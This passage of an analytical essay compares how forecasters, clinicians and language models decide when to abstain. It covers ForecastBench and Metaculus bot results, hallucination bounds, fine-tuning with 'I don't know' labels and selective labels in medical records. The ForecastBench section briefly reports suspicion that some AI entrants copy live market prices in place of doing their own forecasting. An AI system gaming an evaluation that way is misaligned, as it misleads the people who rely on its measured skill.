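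In *Effects of Choice Restriction on Accuracy and User Experience*, Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021) directly tested the effect of letting novices recruited online choose which questions to forecast. In one experiment, 270 people each forecast three questions about politics, conflict or economics. Some received three random questions, and others picked three from a menu of 5, 10, 15 or 25. People who chose from the largest menu rated their prior knowledge of the topics at 2.12 on average, compared with 1.55 for those with no choice, but their forecasts were no more accurate (p = 0.71).

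In a second experiment, all 307 participants forecast the three questions they had ranked highest, but half were told that the questions had been assigned at random. Accuracy again didn't differ between the groups (p = 0.64). Because both groups had the questions they wanted, this shows only that feeling they had chosen them made little difference.

The menu experiment is better evidence, but it could have missed a small benefit. It also measured accuracy by the raw Brier score, which depends heavily on how predictable a question is. If people chose harder questions and forecast them better than others would have, the two effects could have cancelled out in the score. Comparing their scores with the crowd's on the same questions would have corrected for difficulty.

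Even so, the result fits the task. Widmer and colleagues cite research in which people who chose their own general-knowledge questions produced more accurate group answers than people who were assigned questions. On such questions, people can tell fairly well whether they remember something, as Koriat and Goldsmith's students could. A forecaster has to judge whether they are good at predicting a kind of event, and knowing a lot about Syria is only weak evidence of that.

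### Blank answers in surveys of economists

Central banks regularly survey professional economic forecasters about inflation, growth and unemployment. Some surveys ask for both a single figure and a probability for each range of outcomes. Forecasters can leave a question blank or miss a round, usually without affecting a score.

Blank answers can hide a rise in uncertainty because the bank averages only the responses it receives. Suppose a survey has 50 economists. In a calm quarter, 40 of them give forecasts with a spread of 0.5 percentage points and 10 give a spread of 1 point, so the average is 0.6. In a turbulent quarter, 25 would give 0.5 and 25 would give 1, raising the average to 0.75. But if 20 of the less certain economists leave the question blank, the published average is 0.58, and uncertainty appears to have fallen since the calm quarter even though it rose.

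An analyst can reduce this problem by comparing only economists who answered in both quarters, although that excludes those who dropped out because they were unsure. A blank may also mean that the economist was on holiday or had changed jobs, and the analyst cannot distinguish these cases from abstention without asking.

### Weather warnings and the cost-loss ratio

Weather forecasters rarely have a good reason to withhold a probability, because people can use even a low one. Suppose protecting against bad weather costs C and prevents a loss of D. Protection is worth it on average when pD > C, or

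p > C/D.

This is the cost-loss ratio, which is equivalent to the doctor's treatment threshold, with C as the harm of acting needlessly and D − C as the benefit of acting when the event occurs.

A fruit grower who can spend €1,000 on heating an orchard to prevent a frost loss of €20,000 should do so if the probability of frost is above 5%. A neighbour with a hardier crop, who would lose only €2,500, should heat above 40%. If the forecast is 20%, only the first grower should heat.

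Suppose frost occurs on 3% of nights at that time of year, and the forecaster feels too unsure about the night to give a forecast. The first grower, with only the base rate to go on, would leave the heaters off. If the true risk is 20%, the grower's expected loss is €4,000, compared with a €1,000 heating bill. The lack of a forecast therefore costs the grower €3,000 on average, even though the forecaster would have predicted that frost probably wouldn't happen.

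An official warning is harder to get right than a probability because it sets one threshold for everybody. If a service warns of frost at 20%, the warning comes too late for a grower who would act at a lower probability and too early for one who would act only at a higher probability. People reasonably take the absence of a warning to mean that the risk is low, so staying silent isn't abstaining. A service that can't assess the risk, perhaps because its radar has failed, should tell people that it can't.

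### How AI forecasters compare with people

On the standard tests, AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best human forecasters. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

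The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the newest models answered different questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that the institute adjusts the Brier scores for question difficulty to compensate. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human score stays fixed. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute accepts that its adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

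Metaculus has a fairer test, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the leading bots forecast the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score against the professionals for each season, where 0 means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
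| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest difference is far too small to separate from chance (p = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Bots have also done well against the public. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that they held five of the top ten places in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup on 20 August, including first. (De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting bots.)

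Forecasters with the same accuracy score can differ in calibration, because a Brier or Peer score combines calibration with discrimination. In the hospital example, a forecaster who gives every patient 20% is perfectly calibrated and has an expected Brier score of 0.16. Another might give 20% to the patients whose risk is 5%, and 50% to those whose risk is 35%. That forecaster is always 15 points too high but can tell the groups apart, and has the same expected score. Comparing the calibration of people and bots would require grouping each side's forecasts by probability and counting how often the events in each group happened.

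### Whether AI forecasters may abstain

ForecastBench allows almost no abstention. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that a model has to forecast at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and that the benchmark enters 50% for any question the model skips. A skipped question therefore gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. If a market correctly puts an event at 97%, submitting that price instead has an expected score of 0.03.

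In Metaculus' bot tournaments, a bot gets 0 for each question it skips. Bots are ranked by total points, so skipping can lower the rank of a bot with a high average score. According to Metaculus' analysis of the Spring 2026 tournament, the bot futuresearch forecast only 51 of the 297 questions and came 41st, although its average score would have put it in the top five. Another bot, Preseen-Chestnut, answered 71 of the 99 questions that the professionals also answered, and came 15th on that set. It would have come fifth if it had kept up its average on all 99.

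Those high averages could reflect good selection or luck. Preseen-Chestnut's average of 23 points has a 95% confidence interval from 11 to 35. Metaculus doesn't say why the bots missed questions, and a bot may miss one because its software failed. The professionals missed almost no questions, and seven of the ten answered all 99, so there is little human selection to compare with.

### Copying the market price

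Entrants in ForecastBench can defer in one way, by submitting the market's price as their own forecast. The benchmark supplies each market question with the price from ten days before forecasts are due. Some superforecasters in 2024 appear to have relied on it, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

Most AI systems would have done at least as well by deferring every time. Dominus compared the 273 entries on the leaderboard in August 2026 with a hypothetical entrant that always submits the price supplied, and 204 did no better. ForecastBench's own models had a median score of 68.1 on the benchmark's 100-point index when given the price, while the price alone would have scored 70.9. Without the price they scored 51.5, barely above the 50 they would have got by answering "50%" to every question.

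A stricter test compares the forecasts with the market's price on the day they were due. No entrant was given that price, but some could have looked it up. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and after a correction for running so many tests, none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Both did significantly better without the correction, and leaving it out is defensible because other people had singled them out before Dominus ran the analysis.

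By the earlier formula, most systems moved away from the crowd on questions where the crowd was nearer the truth. They might have done better by choosing which questions to forecast themselves. Across all entries, forecasts did best relative to the market when its price was near 50%, and half of all the market questions had a price within 5 points of 0% or 100%. A system could copy the market price when it was close to 0% or 100% and make its own forecasts for the rest. This would probably help the weaker systems most, since the strongest ones showed much less of this pattern.

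Some systems may already do something like this. Several of the top 30 entries gave forecasts within half a percentage point of the market price on 41% to 67% of questions. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment suspects that entrants fetch live prices instead of doing their own analysis, but Dominus notes that a forecast can resemble the price without being a copy.

No published study seems to directly compare how well people and AI systems choose which questions to forecast. A researcher could make a rough comparison from the ForecastBench records by checking whether each forecaster's departures from the supplied price improved the Brier score. But only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026, far too few to detect a gain as small as 0.006 per question.

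## How differences in training data upset the comparison

Clinicians, forecasters and language models base their confidence on different experience. A model learns first from text, a clinician from patients and a forecaster from events. The same question can therefore be easy for one and impossible for another, even if all three use the same threshold.

### Facts that appear once in the text

Before a language model becomes a chatbot, developers train it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Kalai and colleagues proved that this stage leads to errors even if every statement in the text is true. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthday facts in the text appear exactly once, one of their results implies that a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

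The proof uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, covering 200 people once each and 100 people eight times each. Statements that appear only once make up 20% of the total, so by Turing's estimate, the next birthday statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of being about someone new. A model could memorise all 300 birthdays, but it would have to guess a new person's, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. The number of facts the model saw once therefore indicates how many it never saw, though the model may still get the facts it saw once right.

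The full result is that, with a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is no lower than

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that contain the only answer to their question, and E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday). The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those in the text. With s = 20% and δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million.

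The bound assumes that each question has one correct answer, which can be written in only one way and gives no clue to the answer to any other question. It also assumes that the training text contains no false statements. Real text does contain them, and Kalai and colleagues expect this to cause more errors. Finally, the bound assumes that questions come up as often as they do in the training text, so a quiz about obscure people would produce more errors than the bound implies, and a quiz about celebrities would produce fewer.

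The bound is useful only if δ is small. Pretraining tends to make it small, but later training can teach the model to decline to answer far more often than writers do in the pretraining text, so a finished chatbot can have a lower error rate. The bound also doesn't explain every error. Models often invent book and article references, although most publications are mentioned many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store such details less reliably than databases do.

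### Would more admissions of ignorance help?

Kalai and colleagues concluded that adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text would not remove models' overconfidence. Their proof allowed for any number of such admissions. This challenges the common explanation that models are overconfident because people rarely write down what they don't know.

Suppose someone adds 1,000 "I don't know" replies to the training data in the birthday example, spread over people in the same proportions as the birthdays. A model that matches this text declines half the time, whether or not it has seen the birthday. Facts that appear once now make up 200 of the 2,000 examples, so the model gets about 10% of all questions wrong instead of 20%. But it answers only half of them, so 20% of its answers are still wrong. To lower that rate, the "I don't know" replies would have to be concentrated on questions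 the model can't answer, but writers say "I don't know" when they themselves lack the answer.

*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) provides some evidence for this from small models that had no training on human feedback. Roughly 4% of the English models' replies expressed doubt, whether the questions were familiar or unfamiliar. Classical Chinese texts are full of phrases such as "This foolish minister does not know", but their writers used them out of courtesy. Replies from the model trained on those texts didn't express significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions either. The models' internal probabilities, however, showed more uncertainty on unfamiliar material. The test was small, with only 30 questions in English and 10 in Japanese.

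### When the labeller knows more or less than the model

The same mismatch arises when labellers write example answers for a model to imitate. Gao (2021) pointed out in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* that this mismatch can make a model too confident or too cautious. When the labeller knows a fact that the model doesn't, the example teaches the model to state things it has no basis for, and when only the model knows the fact, the example teaches it to withhold what it knows.

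Suppose a labeller can answer 80 of 100 questions and the model can answer 60, including 50 that the labeller can also answer. The labeller answers those 80 and writes "I don't know" for the other 20. The model can't answer 30 of the questions the labeller answered, but it can answer 10 of those marked "I don't know".

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the effect of using labels that reflect a different model's knowledge. They trained Llama 2 7B to decline trivia questions unless it had answered them correctly in all ten attempts. They repeated the training with labels based on what two other models, Mistral and Baichuan 2, didn't know. The table shows the results as shares of all test questions. The original Llama model could reliably answer about 45% of these questions.

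| Source of the "I don't know" labels | Right | Wrong | Withheld despite being known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 itself | 28.6% | 6.0% | 19.2% |
| Mistral | 18.4% | 3.3% | 27.7% |
| Baichuan 2 | 8.9% | 1.7% | 36.4% |

When trained on Baichuan's labels, Llama declined to answer about four fifths of the questions it could answer correctly. But the other models' labels also included more "I don't know" replies than Llama's own, which could have made it abstain more often even without a mismatch between the labels and what it could answer.

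Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, avoided this problem by keeping the number of "I don't know" labels the same. The model declined more often as new questions became less familiar when they put the labels on questions unfamiliar to it, but familiarity made no difference when they put the labels on random questions.

They also found that models answer unfamiliar questions by copying the answers given to unfamiliar questions in training. In one multiple-choice experiment, the correct answer to every unfamiliar training question was B or C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C.

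Training a model on correct answers it doesn't know can also damage its existing knowledge. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) trained Google's PaLM 2-S on a set of questions, half of which it had never answered correctly in 170 attempts. The model learned the familiar half first, and its accuracy on new questions peaked at 43.0%. By the time it had also memorised the unfamiliar half, accuracy had fallen to 38.8%.

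Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the unfamiliar answers with "I don't know". At its best point in training, the new model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, it gave about 7 fewer right answers and 35 fewer wrong ones than the model trained on correct answers alone. Its accuracy on answered questions didn't fall with longer training.

Like Wei and colleagues, they suggested that learning unfamiliar answers teaches a model to make others up. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found a better explanation for the damage to existing knowledge. They taught a small model which countries invented places were in, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random codes. Learning 10,000 facts about places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places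 by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the codes. With a million facts, the drops were 39 points for realistic names and at most 4 for codes. New facts seem to interfere with old facts about similar names, because both kinds of fact should have done similar damage if the model had simply learned to make things up.

The damage is largely avoidable. In an experiment with real facts, Kaplan and colleagues cut the loss in accuracy from about 15 points to 2 by penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier predictions. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that mixing old facts into the training data was only a partial remedy. Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy only on facts the model had known well, so their results don't conflict with evidence from Kang and colleagues that models imitate their training examples when they don't know the answer.

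### Feedback in medicine and forecasting

Doust, MacIsaac and colleagues (2026) write in *General practitioners do not need to be certain* that doctors become experts by seeing many cases and getting reliable feedback. General practice provides plenty of cases but patchy feedback. In one British study they cite, GPs could diagnose with certainty fewer than half of the patients who came with a new problem. When a GP sends a child home with a mild infection, the child usually recovers and the parents have no reason to report it. If the child gets worse, they may end up in a hospital that never tells the GP.

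GPs can get more feedback by booking an early review or telling patients which symptoms should bring them back, and they see many patients for years. But patients are more likely to return if they are still ill, so this feedback is still one-sided. Hospital doctors' feedback is even more so, because they see a GP's missed diagnoses and unnecessary referrals but not the many cases the GP managed well. Doust and colleagues say this leads hospital doctors to overestimate how often GPs get things wrong.

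Forecasters on public platforms nearly always learn the outcome, even of questions they skipped, so they can check whether skipping was wise. But luck can hide a small advantage over the crowd for a long time.

During reinforcement learning, a language model may get feedback on a huge number of answers, but only on questions whose answers a grader can check. The grading is often based on accuracy alone, which rewards guessing. Researchers at OpenAI argue that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, while models are always taking a test. A model in everyday use usually gets no feedback on whether its answer harmed anyone.

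### Errors that no one records

Medical records have another gap, the selective labels problem, which arises when past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. *Battling Antibiotic Resistance* (2019) gives the example of bail, where a court can find out whether a defendant would commit a crime only if a judge releases them. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions it is meant to improve.

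The next table shows an invented example of 1,000 patients with symptoms that could mean bowel cancer. The GP refers 200 of them, all aged 50 or over, and only those patients are tested.

| | Patients | With cancer | Actual risk | Cancers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 200 | 12 | 6% | 12 |
| Not referred, 50 or over | 700 | 3 | 0.4% | 0 |
| Not referred, under 50 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 0 |

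According to the records, the GP caught every cancer, but the GP actually missed 8 of 20. The younger patients had a 5% risk, above the 3% threshold in English guidance, so the GP should have referred them. Hospital letters won't reveal the mistake, because they cover only patients the GP referred.

A model trained on these records can learn the same mistake. If the developer counts everyone without a recorded cancer as healthy, the model learns to predict no risk for patients under 50, and testing it on the same records won't reveal the error. If the developer uses only the tested patients, the model has no data on anyone under 50. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that a model can only extrapolate to such patients, and that no one can measure human or machine accuracy on cases without a recorded outcome.

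More records of the same kind won't help if the same patients are missing. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) separates the amount of data from the mix of patients in a simulation that makes recorded outcomes scarcer for older, higher-risk patients while keeping the total roughly constant.

Following all 1,000 patients for long enough would reveal most of the missed cancers. *Battling Antibiotic Resistance* avoids the problem by using only patients who had a laboratory test, so the results are known whatever the doctor prescribed. Its conclusions may not apply to patients whom doctors chose not to test.

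Sometimes the missing outcome can never be observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) concerns patients with an uncertain neurological prognosis, where the treatment decision can prevent anyone from finding out whether the patient would have recovered. To evaluate the model on these patients, the paper uses experts' guesses about what would have happened. This is probably the best available option, but a model that makes the same mistakes as the experts will score better than it should.

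Trivia tests don't have this problem, because a tester can check a model's forced answers.

### How this spoils a comparison of thresholds

If exam questions appear in a model's training data, they can raise its confidence without improving its clinical skill. Suppose a model answers 100 exam questions and abstains on the rest. It saw 50 of the 100 in training and gets them all right, but it gets only 40 of the 50 new ones right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 9, its 90% accuracy is just enough to break even. In a clinic where every case is new, its accuracy would be 80%, and it would lose 100 points for every 100 answers.

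Doctors also practise on past exam questions, but a model may have seen far more of them. Kalai and colleagues note that Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, has a private set to detect whether models have learned the public ones.

The mix of cases matters too, because a disease that is rare in a doctor's practice may not be rare in a model's training data. Doust and colleagues report that 170 common conditions account for 85% of the problems GPs manage, while one in ten consultations involves one of thousands of rarer conditions. A GP may never see a particular rare disease that appears in dozens of case reports in the training data. But the data may contain little about how an ordinary illness looks on its first day, because few people write about that.

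Suppose a GP and a model both abstain when their confidence is below 75%. The GP is 90% confident on common cases and 40% on rare ones, while the model is 70% confident on common cases and 85% on rare ones. On a test with 80 common cases and 20 rare ones, the GP abstains 20 times and the model 80 times. On a test with 20 common cases and 80 rare ones, the GP abstains 80 times and the model 20 times. Anyone who judged caution by the abstention rate would reach opposite conclusions from the two tests.

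Doctors also have information that the model lacks. Doust and colleagues say that clinicians often notice "soft" information that statistical models leave out. A doctor who sees that a patient is grey and sweating might be 90% sure of a heart attack, while the written notes justify only 60%. Both figures can be well calibrated. With a threshold of 75%, the doctor should answer and a model given only the notes should abstain.

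Unrecorded information can also distort training. If doctors order tests for the patients who look sickest, the tested patients will be sicker than untested patients with identical notes. A model trained on the tested patients will then overestimate the risk for the untested ones.

### The case for comparing them anyway

The threshold formula L/(1 + L), where L is the error penalty, doesn't depend on where confidence comes from. Students differ in what they have learned, but Koriat and Goldsmith could still measure each one's threshold. Researchers can do the same with a doctor and a model. If L rises from 1 to 9, both should raise their threshold from 50% to 90%, whatever they have read or seen.

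This is a good argument for comparing how people and models act on their confidence. It doesn't justify comparing their abstention rates or total scores, which also depend on what they know. It also doesn't justify comparing thresholds from different tests, such as GPT-4o's 77% and the students' thresholds.

Training data may also affect the threshold. Llama withheld more answers after training on Baichuan's labels, but Cheng and colleagues didn't measure its confidence separately, so either lower confidence or a higher threshold could explain the change.

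### A fair test

Researchers could avoid both leaked answers and selective labels by asking clinicians and a model for predictions, such as whether patients who have just had a heart attack will be back in hospital within a month. The answers can't be in the training data because no one knows them yet. The researchers should include every eligible patient, not just those a doctor chose to refer, and use national records to find patients who go to a different hospital. They should also hide the predictions from the doctors treating the patients, who might otherwise change the treatment and so the outcome.

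The AI systems and the clinicians should get the same written file and the same access to search tools. A second group of clinicians could also examine the patients, which would show how much the examination adds.

Everyone should choose between "yes", "no" and "I don't know", with the same stated penalty for a wrong answer. If 20% of patients return, always answering "no" is right 80% of the time. A penalty of 3 sets the threshold at 75%, so it gives participants little reason to abstain. A penalty of 9 raises the threshold to 90%, so participants have to identify the patients at lowest risk. Repeating the test with other penalties would show whether participants' thresholds change as they should. RadLE 2.0 gave radiologists and models the same options and scoring rule, but it didn't vary the penalty. Clinicians should also have something to lose from a wrong answer, unlike Koriat and Goldsmith's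 students, who knew they would never have to pay.

To measure confidence separately, the researchers should also have everyone answer every question and state a probability, without the option to abstain. Half of the clinicians should do this before the main test and half after it, since the order affected the students' thresholds. The model should do it in a separate conversation, so that its earlier replies can't influence it.

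The researchers can then use some of the patients to correct for each side's overconfidence or underconfidence. On the remaining patients, they can compare the actual decisions with those a 90% threshold would have produced. The results for 1,000 patients might look like this (the figures are invented).

| | Answered | Right | Wrong | Score at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, own decisions | 300 | 285 | 15 | 150 |
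| Clinicians, 90% threshold applied | 400 | 378 | 22 | 180 |
| Model, own decisions | 800 | 700 | 100 | −200 |
| Model, 90% threshold applied | 450 | 427 | 23 | 220 |

In this example, the clinicians make much better decisions than the model, although they are slightly too cautious. The model loses 420 points by answering too often, but its confidence may be at least as useful as theirs. With the right threshold, it would score 40 points more than they would. That gap could easily be due to chance, because each score has a margin of error of at least 75 points. Ruling out chance could take as many as 10,000 patients, shared among many clinicians.
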